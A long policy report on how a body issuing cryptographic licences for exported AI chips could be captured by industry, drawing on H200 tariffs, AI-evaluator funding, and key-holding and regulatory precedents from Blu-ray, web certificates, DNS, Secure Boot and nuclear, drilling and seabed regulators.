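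For the H200, the US government found a way to collect 25 per cent through an import tariff. Nvidia's supplier makes the chip in Taiwan, so a shipment to China would not normally pass through the United States. But BIS's January 2026 rule requires testing by an American laboratory, which brings the chips into the country. The day before BIS put the rule into effect, Trump issued Proclamation 11,002, which imposes the tariff on chips of this kind. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly, and perhaps only, on chips bound for other countries.

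### The legal objections

Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this power could include charging licence fees. But the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that a tariff that exempts nearly every domestic use does little to reduce imports. The government required the chips to enter the country and then charged the tariff on entry. Defenders can reply that a company could avoid the charge by making the chips in America, which would serve the law's purpose.

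The Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS issues licences, is a more direct obstacle because it says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, argues that the tariff is such a fee and that the government has merely moved its collection from licensing to customs. The Congressional Research Service calls the question debatable and found no court decision interpreting the ban.

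The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exported goods because they burdened the export itself. It allows a user fee that matches the cost of a government service, but a charge of 25 per cent of a chip's value is not based on the cost of reviewing a licence. By contrast, Tom's Hardware notes that the State Department charges arms makers fixed annual fees under a law that authorises them.

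These limits would also apply to a key-holding body. A modest fee that covered the cost of processing licences would probably pass the constitutional test. But if Congress gave the job to BIS under the present export law, BIS could not charge even that fee unless Congress amended that law.

Few of the companies best placed to sue have a reason to. Nvidia and AMD could challenge the tariff, but if they won, the government might stop granting the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only for company records. Dong argues that many others have standing, the legal right to sue, because the licences injure them. Her list includes Huawei, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would get better chips. California might also qualify, since the charge reduces Nvidia's taxable profit.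 A frontier developer that sued would threaten a source of income for the government and for its own main supplier.

### How much money has arrived?

The H20 arrangement raised very little. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licences. If the government collected its full 15 per cent, it received about $9 million. China had discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

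Nvidia reported that licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, and that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. The $2.4 billion Nvidia earned in China in the next quarter came from licensed sales of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

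25% of $2.4 billion is $600 million, and the previous quarter might add as much as $250 million. The true total could be lower, because the sales figure may include chips that did not pay the tariff and customs charges it on the import value, which may be less than the final price. It could also be higher. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which cites Reuters. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, over six times the quarter's reported sales. Either that count is wrong or most of the chips had not yet been counted as revenue. If they all passed through American customs, the tariff on them would have been several billion dollars.

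### Can a seller's partner judge the sale?

Even the lower figure is larger than BIS's annual budget of $235 million. If companies had sold all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved, again at $25,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $5.5 billion, or 23 times that budget.

A government that ignored revenue would approve a sale when its other benefits, B, exceeded the expected harm, H. A government that takes a share t of the sale's value V has a reason to approve when

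B + tV > H.

For 1,000 chips worth $25 million, tV is $6.25 million, so the government would gain from approving the sale even if the sale's expected harm exceeded its other benefits by up to that amount.

Counting this revenue is a problem because it is certain, immediate and easy to measure, while the harm from a chip that helps China's military is uncertain, distant and may fall partly on allies. An economist might defend the formula because the money is a real benefit to taxpayers, but export law directs officials to consider national security and foreign policy rather than income. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected in 2025 that the H20 deal made American security look "negotiable for the right fee".

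The evidence that money has swayed decisions is weak. Tariffs go to the Treasury, so no licensing officer's salary depends on them, and $5.5 billion is about a thousandth of federal revenue. Trump also had diplomatic reasons to allow the sales. In November 2026 the Treasury helped force through the remote-access rule. It seems to have put security first, although the rule also made licensed chips more attractive to Chinese companies that could no longer rent chips remotely.

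The government limited its own temptation in one respect with the January rule, which, according to Financial Express, caps a company's shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity it ships to American customers. Routing chips through the United States should also create customs records of how many left for China, which inspectors could compare with Nvidia's own figures. A key-holding body could keep that benefit without the tariff.

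### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government also agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel, an American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, made the agreement.

Intel sells AI chips, though far fewer than Nvidia. If a licensing decision against a competitor added $1 billion to Intel's value, the government's shares would gain about $100 million. A whole department can't stay out of a case the way an official who owns shares can. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which made the regulator and the company it regulates shareholders in the same firm.

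A minority stake without a board seat gives the government little power over Intel, and there is no public evidence that the stake has affected a licence. The risk would grow if the government took shares in more chipmakers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could legislate on how far export decisions may consider opportunities to gain revenue or shares in companies.

Kirkwood asks whether countries that rely on Nvidia to build their AI infrastructure will keep pursuing competition inquiries against it. An international key-holding body could likewise include other governments that own no chipmaker's shares and receive no tariffs, but depend on Nvidia for chips.

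### How AI evaluators handle the problem

Organisations that test AI models already have to decide whether to take money from the companies they judge. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, relies on donations. It has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits.

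The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million in donations. Its backers included some current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, also backed it. A body that refuses money from AI companies can still have financial ties to them, because many of the people willing to pay for AI oversight made money from AI.

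Governments pay for their own testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, much less. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a partly company-funded programme of research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among its early backers, and OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million. The money goes to outside researchers, not the institute's testers, but an official who had praised a company's gift might find it awkward to criticise that company soon afterwards.

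None of these evaluators can compel a company to cooperate. A company could withdraw METR's access to a model even though METR never charged it, so control over access gives companies some of the influence that fees would. A key-holding body would not have this weakness if the law let it demand information and refuse a licence to anyone who withheld it. Tax funding would then protect the body better than it protects the institutes, provided that Congress set the budget for several years at a time and a chipmaker could not get it reopened whenever the body refused a licence.

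## What has happened to bodies that already hold keys for an industry?

Four industries already depend on organisations that hold signing keys. Film studios use such keys to protect Blu-ray discs, and websites use them to prove their identity. Other keys protect the internet's address system from forged answers and personal computers from malicious start-up software. The newest arrangement dates from about 2012, so all four have a record to examine.

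| Question | Blu-ray discs | Website certificates | Internet's root key | PC start-up software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | A licensing body that eight companies founded | Dozens of certificate issuers | ICANN, a non-profit | Microsoft, under a higher key that each PC maker holds |
| Who governs? | The founding companies | Issuers and browser makers, who vote on common rules | ICANN's board | Microsoft |
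| Who pays? | Makers of players and discs, and film distributors | Mostly website owners | Companies that sell domain names | Mainly Microsoft |
| Who has lost access? | Makers of players that hackers broke | Symantec and Entrust, among others | Nobody | Some Linux users, temporarily |
| Who could overrule the holder? | Arbitrators, courts and governments | Browser makers | ICANN's member groups and California's attorney general | PC makers, computer owners and competition authorities |

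### Blu-ray players

Studios encrypt the films they release on Blu-ray, and players decrypt them using device keys, which are secret numbers stored inside each player. Manufacturers get these keys from the licensing body for the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), whose founders are Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Panasonic, Toshiba, Intel, IBM and Microsoft. Each disc also carries a block of data from which a licensed player can calculate the key to the film. To cut off a player, the body changes the block on new discs so that the player can't calculate their keys, though it can still play older discs.

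The body used this power in 2007, after hackers watched a PC playback program's code as it ran and found keys that unlocked high-definition discs. Fox News (2015) quotes the body's chairman, Michael Ayers, as saying that it was deactivating the keys of InterVideo, the program's maker, which had updated its player. Customers who installed the update could watch new discs. Hackers extracted new keys within months.

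The *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), the contract that manufacturers sign, lets AACS LA revoke keys only for a short list of reasons, such as a leaked key or a proven flaw that is about to expose one. Other breaches of the contract are not grounds for revocation. A manufacturer that objects can go to an arbitrator, who should try to decide within a month, and whoever wants the revocation has to prove the case. AACS LA need not consult the manufacturer if a court, the National Security Agency or another government authority orders the revocation.

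Founders and other large licensees can also request a revocation by submitting sworn evidence. The body can dismiss a request without telling the manufacturer only if all its members find the evidence inadequate. One member with an interest in enforcement can therefore stop the others from quietly dismissing a complaint against a company they favor. BIS had no such rule in the Megaspeed case, where Commerce could hold up the listing alone.

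The body's fees give it little reason to favour anyone. A manufacturer pays $25,000 to $40,000 a year, plus at most about ten cents per player. The body may raise its fees only as its costs rise.

Its rules on analogue cables were less even-handed. The rules, which the digital rights group EFF quoted when they were published, limited players made after 2010 to standard-definition pictures over analogue cables and barred players made after 2013 from sending any. A studio could also flag a disc to lower the picture quality on older players, according to Consumer Reports (2011). Studios feared that people would copy films through those cables. But as Consumer Reports pointed out, hackers had already cracked AACS, so the rules probably harmed people with older televisions more than they harmed pirates.

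IEEE Spectrum's *Loser DVD Copy Protection Take 2* explains that studios would have liked to prevent all copying, while electronics companies wanted customers to move films freely between devices, because that helps sell devices. But nobody buys a player without films to watch, so the studios had the stronger position. Much of the burden would fall on viewers, who had no seat on the body.

Viewers have had little success elsewhere. American law forbids breaking the encryption, and the Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years. It allows some, such as short clips for teaching, but Public Knowledge's *Oceans Rise, Cities Fall, DVD Ban Remains* criticizes it for refusing, in all six rounds from 2000 to 2015, to let people copy their own discs. Some people only wanted to play their discs on Linux, a free operating system. In 2024 the Office turned down a request from a group of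 educators, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

AACS LA has since tightened its checks on manufacturers. Its original contract let a manufacturer become an approved tester and certify its own players, much as Boeing's employees certified its aircraft, although AACS LA could audit the results. For the newer Ultra HD discs, AACS LA's *License AACS* describes an additional two-step security review of each product by a consultant it has authorised.

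### Website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Certificate issuers sign these statements, usually for a fee, and each browser has a list of the issuers it accepts. A website owner can choose any issuer on the list, so an issuer can win customers by checking less carefully and working faster. American savings banks had a similar choice of supervisors before 2008.

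Issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs the votes of two thirds of the issuers and at least half of the browser makers plus one. *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022* (Zacharopoulos, 2024) lists 21 issuers and three browser makers (Apple, Google and Mozilla) as voting on a procedural question in May 2024. With that turnout, eight issuers could block a rule. But the Forum cannot punish an issuer that breaks its rules, because it "has no regulatory or industry powers over its members" (CA/Browser Forum, *CA Browser Forum Bylaws v2.5*).

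The issuers' veto has not always prevented rule changes. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. All the browser makers that voted supported the change, but most issuers opposed it and the proposal failed. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla followed, and the issuers had to comply.

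Sectigo's *Root Causes 486 47 Day Maximum Term Ballot Passes CABF* reports that the Forum voted in 2025 to cut the limit in stages, reaching 47 days in March 2029. Apple's Clint Wilson wrote the proposal. HARICA, a Greek academic issuer, had argued that 100 days would bring enough of the security benefit with less work, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. No issuer voted against the final version, although several abstained. Some may have been persuaded, but they also knew what Apple had done last time.

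#### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was one of the largest issuers. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said employees had created them for testing, and it dismissed those responsible. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates, including some from a Korean partner that Symantec had allowed to issue on its behalf.

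That March, Google's engineers proposed that Chrome gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. They said Symantec had failed to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127. Mozilla backed a similar plan, and in August Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Chrome rejected the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October.

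Entrust lost its place as a trusted certificate issuer in 2024. That March it found that it had issued more than 20,000 certificates without a required detail. The rules gave it a few days to revoke them, but it delayed because revocation would disrupt its customers. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing years of broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple took similar steps, and in early 2025 Entrust sold the business to Sectigo. Five weeks before Google's announcement, Entrust had been one of the 21 issuers voting in the Forum.

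The browser makers' ability to act alone was the main safeguard in both cases. Issuers would have had to vote against one of their own to punish Symantec through the Forum, and the Forum had no penalty to impose. Google and Mozilla could remove an issuer with a software update, and they had a reason to, because a browser that accepted false certificates would expose its users to fraud.

They could not have acted so confidently without public evidence. Ayer, who worked for neither side, found Symantec's mistakes in the public logs where issuers record new certificates. If the only copies had been in Symantec's files, Google would have had to rely on Symantec's own count of the affected certificates.

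Symantec still got more time because of its size. Nineteen months passed between Google's proposal and the final cut-off, because an immediate ban would have broken a large share of the web's secure sites. Entrust, a smaller issuer, had less than five months, though its existing certificates kept working until they expired, as licences would on an offline chip.

The safeguard also gives a few companies a great deal of power. Google runs its own certificate issuer, so it may gain when Chrome drops a competitor. Few people think this explains the Symantec or Entrust decisions, since the evidence was public and Mozilla reached similar conclusions. But Google might be tempted in a closer case. A 2024 European Union law limits browser makers' discretion by requiring them to recognise certificates from issuers that European governments have approved, with an exception for well-founded security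 concerns. Hundreds of security researchers objected, partly because a captured or careless government could protect a bad issuer.

For AI chips, the chipmaker would be in the browser maker's position, because its firmware determines which issuer's licences a chip accepts. Google dropped Symantec for being too lax, but Nvidia would have more reason to drop an issuer that was too strict.

### The internet's root key

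The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, a chain of digital signatures has let computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine. The chain starts with one private key, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) keeps in secure facilities on the east and west coasts of the United States.

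ICANN uses the key in ceremonies, usually four times a year. A month or two beforehand, Verisign, which maintains the list of top-level domains such as .com and .org, sends ICANN the working keys that need signatures for the coming quarter. Staff from both organisations, outside auditors and volunteers from the internet community attend the ceremonies, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

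Each volunteer has a physical key to a box containing something the ceremony needs, not a copy of the secret number, and enough volunteers must attend for the signing to go ahead. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one volunteer describes also checking seals and serial numbers. The box won't open without a second key, which an ICANN employee holds. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), that employee may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. ICANN also broadcasts the ceremonies.

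In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of the volunteers from travelling to ICANN's key-signing ceremony. Staff held it on the 23rd with volunteers watching remotely, and signed nine months' worth of keys in case later ceremonies could not take place. An issuer of chip licences could prepare for an emergency by issuing nine months of licences in advance, but it could not then refuse renewals during those months.

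#### The sale of .org

A week after that ceremony, ICANN's board ended a bitter dispute unrelated to the key's security. Besides guarding the root key, ICANN signs contracts with the companies and non-profits that run top-level domains. Most of its money comes from fees that these operators and the sellers of domain names pay. One operator, Public Interest Registry, belongs to the non-profit Internet Society and runs .org, which many charities use.

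In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and dropped a 10 per cent cap on annual price rises. ICANN had received more than 3,000 public comments, nearly all against the change. In November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos, and another former ICANN executive worked there.

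Charities feared higher prices and a less protective owner. The Internet Society replied that the sale would give it a permanent endowment, and Ethos offered to limit price rises for some years. ICANN spent months reviewing the sale. The office of California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervises ICANN because it is a Californian charity, and on 15 April 2020 he urged ICANN to refuse the sale. The board rejected it on 30 April.

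The dispute does not clearly prove capture. ICANN had removed price caps from other domains too, and may simply have wanted standard contracts. A review panel later found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws in how it removed the caps, but that breach does not show who benefited from it or asked for it. The former executives' involvement was at least a reason for suspicion. The public comments, like those on the American banking rules of 2003, had little effect.

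The ceremonies offered no protection here. The volunteers check that ICANN uses the right key on the right file, and they would have seen nothing wrong if Ethos had owned .org. The attorney general's intervention and months of public protest probably did more to stop the sale. The attorney general had legal authority over ICANN, and ICANN did not depend on him for money.

A key-holding body could likewise have cameras, witnesses and volunteers at every signing while a chipmaker influenced which customers it approved. ICANN consults widely on technical matters, and in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) it asked for comments on a new signature algorithm. Companies have far less money at stake in the choice of algorithm than they had in the price of a .org name.

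### Microsoft's signature on rival software

Since 2012 most personal computers have come with Secure Boot, which checks the signature on start-up software before running it. Nearly all of them accept Microsoft's signature, because their makers want to sell machines that run Windows. It would be impractical for Linux developers to ask every computer maker to accept their signatures too, so they usually go to Microsoft. Red Hat's *Expiration Secure Boot Signing Certificates 2026* explains that Microsoft signs a small program called a shim for each eligible organisation, after a public security review. The shim starts Linux.

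Microsoft therefore holds keys that its competitors need. It has a motive to be slow or difficult, but there is little evidence that it has deliberately shut Linux out. A Spanish association of Linux users complained to the European Commission in 2013, and the Commission said it had no evidence that Microsoft's requirements broke competition law. Many of Microsoft's cloud customers run Linux, so it would lose business if Linux became harder to use. The owner of an ordinary PC can usually switch Secure Boot off.

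Linux users have suffered more from Microsoft's security measures. In 2022 some new laptops built to its strictest security standard refused to start Linux until the owner changed a setting. In August 2024 Microsoft released a Windows update to block an insecure version of a Linux start-up program. It had said the update would skip computers with both Windows and Linux installed, but Linux stopped starting on many of them. Microsoft took nine months to release a permanent fix, and would probably have fixed a similar fault in Windows sooner.

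#### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original certificate for other companies' start-up software expired on 27 June 2026, and the one for Windows expired on 19 October, according to the volunteer-run wiki for Debian, a version of Linux (2026). Zaidi explains in *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* that computers would keep working, despite some headlines suggesting otherwise. Firmware ignores expiry dates because a computer has no reliable way to check the date at start-up.

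After the June deadline, Microsoft could no longer sign new Linux shims with the old certificate. Red Hat prepared by releasing a shim on 10 June signed with both the old and new certificates, according to its *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*. That shim starts on any computer that accepts either certificate. A later shim signed only with the new certificate will not start on a computer that lacks that certificate, so the owner will need an update from Microsoft or the computer's maker.

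The computer makers have a say because they hold the highest key, the Platform Key, which controls who can change the list of accepted signatures. Eclypsium's *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificates Expire 2026* names Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro among the owners of these keys. Their control limits Microsoft's power, but some makers have guarded their keys badly. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that more than 200 device models relied on a test key whose private half had leaked.

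Petrie's offline licences would expire more effectively than Microsoft's certificates because his meter counts the chip's clock cycles and does not need to know the date. If Nvidia ran the licence servers for AMD's chips, AMD's customers would depend on a competitor, as Linux users depend on Microsoft. Unlike Linux users, they could not switch the check off, and a delay like the one in 2024 would idle their data centres.

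### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The people who lost most in these cases usually had no vote. Viewers with old televisions had no seat in AACS, and charities with .org names could comment on the decision on price caps but not block it. For AI chips, the equivalent groups would be start-ups, small cloud companies and people whom smuggled chips might harm. In the certificate and .org cases, the most effective correction came from parties that could act against the keyholder without its approval.

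A key-holding body would be harder to correct than a certificate issuer because its mistakes would be harder to see. If a google.com certificate that Google never requested appears in a log, anyone can tell that something has gone wrong. A chip licence for a smuggler's front company would look like any other and might go unnoticed unless an inspector found the chips missing. The body would also have to judge a customer's intentions, whereas an issuer mostly checks that an applicant controls a website, which software can do in seconds.

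A body that held the keys to AI chips would face more pressure than these bodies do. A website owner can switch certificate issuers the same day, so no single refusal matters much. If a data centre's chips accepted only one issuer, a refusal would stop them within days or weeks, so the owner would have to fight it. Neither AACS nor Microsoft can do anything as drastic to a customer who already owns the equipment. The body's few largest applicants would also be worth far more than anyone who has asked AACS for a player key.

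AACS is the closest technical match, since the people most eager to break its protection have the device and can take it apart. But its players contain secrets that hackers can use to unlock discs, whereas nothing stored in a chip would let a smuggler forge a licence. A smuggler who also could not defeat the meter might try to obtain a genuine licence by deceiving the officials who approve applications or by buying chips from a customer they had already approved.

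## Which safeguards have held in comparable regulators?

Governments were trying to protect regulators from industry long before there were key-holding bodies for Blu-ray players or websites. Some of these regulators resemble a key-holding body because they decide which companies may do something dangerous or valuable. Four have had major reforms, and researchers have compared others with a particular safeguard to those without it.

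### How to judge a safeguard

Comparing a regulator's conduct before and after a reform usually makes the reform look more effective than it was, because legislators tend to act after a disaster. Suppose an agency misses ten serious violations in an average year, and the number varies by chance between five and fifteen. Legislators will probably reform it after a year with fifteen. The next year is likely to be closer to ten, so the reform will seem to have cut missed violations by a third even if it changed nothing. A disaster also frightens companies and inspectors into taking more care for a while, with or without a new law.

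Comparing regulators that have a safeguard with others that lack it can mislead too, because places choose their safeguards. A state whose voters worry about electricity bills may be more likely to appoint an advocate for consumers, and also more likely to elect politicians who keep bills down. The better studies combine the two methods:

effect = (R₁ − R₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

R is some measure of conduct at the reformed regulators and U is the same measure at unreformed ones, before (0) and after (1) the reform. Law and Long's work on cooling-off laws followed this logic and found lower industrial electricity prices for only about four years. But a country normally has one nuclear regulator, so there is no similar unreformed regulator to compare it with. The next best evidence is what a reformed regulator does when the right decision would cost its industry a lot of money.

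A regulator's performance may improve for reasons that have little to do with capture. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) discusses the American agency that oversees pipelines, whose diligence came into question after a deadly gas explosion in California. Industry influence could explain its poor record, but so could a shortage of money, weak legal powers, incompetence, or a decision to tolerate rare accidents that would cost too much to prevent. Giving the agency more inspectors might save lives without changing the industry's influence.

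### America's nuclear regulator

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) explains why combining such roles usually favours industry. Officials under pressure give priority to the economic benefits, which come sooner and are easier to measure than the harm to the public. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

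The separation has lasted for more than half a century, but it did not immediately make the new agency tough. Many of its staff came from the old agency. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could inspect the reactor for cracks, but then let it run until February 2002. When workers inspected it, they found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner money. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power in 2001, so separating promotion from regulation had not removed the staff's reluctance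 to impose costs on a company.

Recent pressure has come from elected politicians. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters of faster licensing reasonably argue that a regulator blamed for accidents but not for power stations that never get built will tend to be too cautious. A key-holding body could become too cautious in the same way if Congress blamed it for every smuggled chip but never for refusing a harmless sale.

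BIS does not have even this separation, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

### Japan's new regulator

Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is outside METI. The law also barred the new authority's officials from returning to organisations that promote nuclear power, so that hopes of promotion at the ministry would not influence their safety decisions.

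Several decisions by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) have been expensive for the companies it regulates. In 2019 it refused to extend the deadline for building backup facilities against terrorist attacks, and in March 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant had to stop because its owner had missed the deadline. From 2021 to 2023 the NRA kept Tokyo Electric, the owner of the Fukushima plant, from restarting its largest remaining power station because of poor security. In 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. A captured regulator could have found a technical excuse to favor the company in any of these cases, so they are good evidence that the post-Fukushima reform changed something.

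But the government still chooses the commissioners. In 2014 it replaced two of the five, which critics called an attempt to remove opponents of restarting reactors, according to AFP's *Japan to replace antinuclear voices on industry watchdog* (2014). One of the new commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, was the only commissioner to vote in 2023 against the most important concession the NRA has made.

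That concession concerned the 60-year limit on a reactor's working life, which had been in the reactor safety law that the NRA applies. The NRA now inspects each reactor after 30 years and at least every ten years after that, but the limit moved to an electricity law that METI administers, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Reactors can now run longer than 60 years if some of that time was spent shut down. METI (2025) has since issued the detailed rules for its own system for approving extensions.

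The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denied yielding to the government and said the authority does not let reactors with worsening deterioration run, regardless of their lifespan, according to Claims Journal (2023). It is reasonable for energy policy to determine how long a country uses nuclear power, and for a safety regulator to decide whether a particular reactor is safe. The problem is that the NRA's staff had discussed the change privately with METI officials in 2022, before the commissioners debated it in public. By then, former METI officials held the top posts on the NRA's staff.

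The ban on returning to METI could not have prevented this, because it applies only to officials leaving the NRA. Since 2015, the NRA has also reportedly interpreted the ban narrowly, letting staff move to parts of METI unrelated to nuclear power. CNIC, an antinuclear campaign group, complains that the NRA accepts staff on loan from the organisations it regulates and puts them in its licensing department, where they meet with those same organisations.

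The NRA has also relaxed the deadline that stopped the Sendai reactor. In April 2026 it approved a plan to start the five-year period for building antiterrorism facilities when a reactor begins operating, instead of when the NRA approves its construction plan, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). There may be good engineering reasons for the extra time, but under the change a reactor can run for up to five years without the facilities. The NRA had refused the industry extra time in 2019, when memories of Fukushima were fresher.

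### Offshore drilling

The US Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling rights, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in April 2010, reports by the Interior Department's inspector general had described improper contacts between the agency's employees and oil companies. Bagley points out that inspectors general have virtually unlimited access to an agency's documents and staff, but they mostly react to fraud and waste and seldom ask whether an industry has distorted the agency's policy.

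After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department split its offshore drilling regulator into three offices. One collected the money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold the leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected the rigs. In 2016 GAO reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The department tightened its rules on preventing blowouts that year, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2023, as the presidency changed hands.

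No disaster on that scale has happened since, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. The previous offshore blowout to shock the country was near Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. If such accidents happen about once in 40 years and the reform had no effect, the chance of going 16 years without one would still be e^(−16/40), or 67 per cent.

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary reversed the reform by signing an order to merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Interior Department justifies the merger as a way to improve coordination and reduce duplication (*Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*). Newsday (2026) reported that the department also wanted to speed up drilling permits and promised to keep existing protections. The environmental group NRDC replies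 that the original split of the bureaus followed an independent commission's finding of dangerous conflicts of interest (*Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

The merger shows how easily a government can reverse a reform that it never wrote into law. One interior secretary created the separate bureaus by order in 2010, and another abolished them the same way. By contrast, Congress created the NRC by statute, and the presidents who wanted more nuclear power have had to work around it. The merger does not prove that the oil industry has captured the Interior Department, and a single bureau may be more efficient.

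Few politicians defended the separate bureaus. When the plan to reunite them came before Congress, some lawmakers seemed not to have heard of it, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), from Rep. Huffman's office. Bagley predicted in 2010 that voters would be unlikely to care much about how Congress organises an agency, which leaves companies with a stake in it to do most of the lobbying.

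### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority decides which companies may explore the seabed in international waters and will eventually decide who may mine it. Of the four reformed regulators, it is the most like an international issuer of chip licences, because member governments control it and companies need its permission. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, it has conflicting duties, since its treaty requires it both to organise mining for the benefit of humanity and to protect the sea.

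Critics accused Michael Lodge, secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) from 2017 to 2024, of siding with mining companies. The blog Southern Fried Science lists allegations that he improperly shared information with them and ran the authority without enough transparency. Lodge denied wrongdoing. In August 2024 the member states replaced him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. She had promised more transparency, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's Carvalho to lead ISA following predecessor's controversial term* (2024).

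Most of the governments that voted in the International Seabed Authority's election had no mining company of their own, and ABC News' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining* counted 32 that wanted a temporary halt to mining. They could therefore vote against an official the industry liked. A body that holds chip keys might lack such voters, since nearly every government wants more chips.

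It is too early to tell how much the new leader has changed. Dialogue Earth's *Next boss of deep sea mining agency promises to rebuild trust* reports that Carvalho herself said the authority's main problem was its governance, and an election does not change that. A commission of experts, which works mostly in closed meetings, still reviews each application. If it recommends approval, the application passes unless two thirds of the authority's council vote against it. An applicant that won over the experts would therefore need the support of just over a third of the council.

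The International Seabed Authority cannot bind countries that have not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and no reform of the authority can change that. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the authority, applied to the United States, which never joined the treaty, for permission to mine in international waters. In July the authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. A chip owner could not leave its issuer so easily, but a government that disliked an international issuer could tell its own chipmakers to change the firmware.

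### Paying someone to argue for the public

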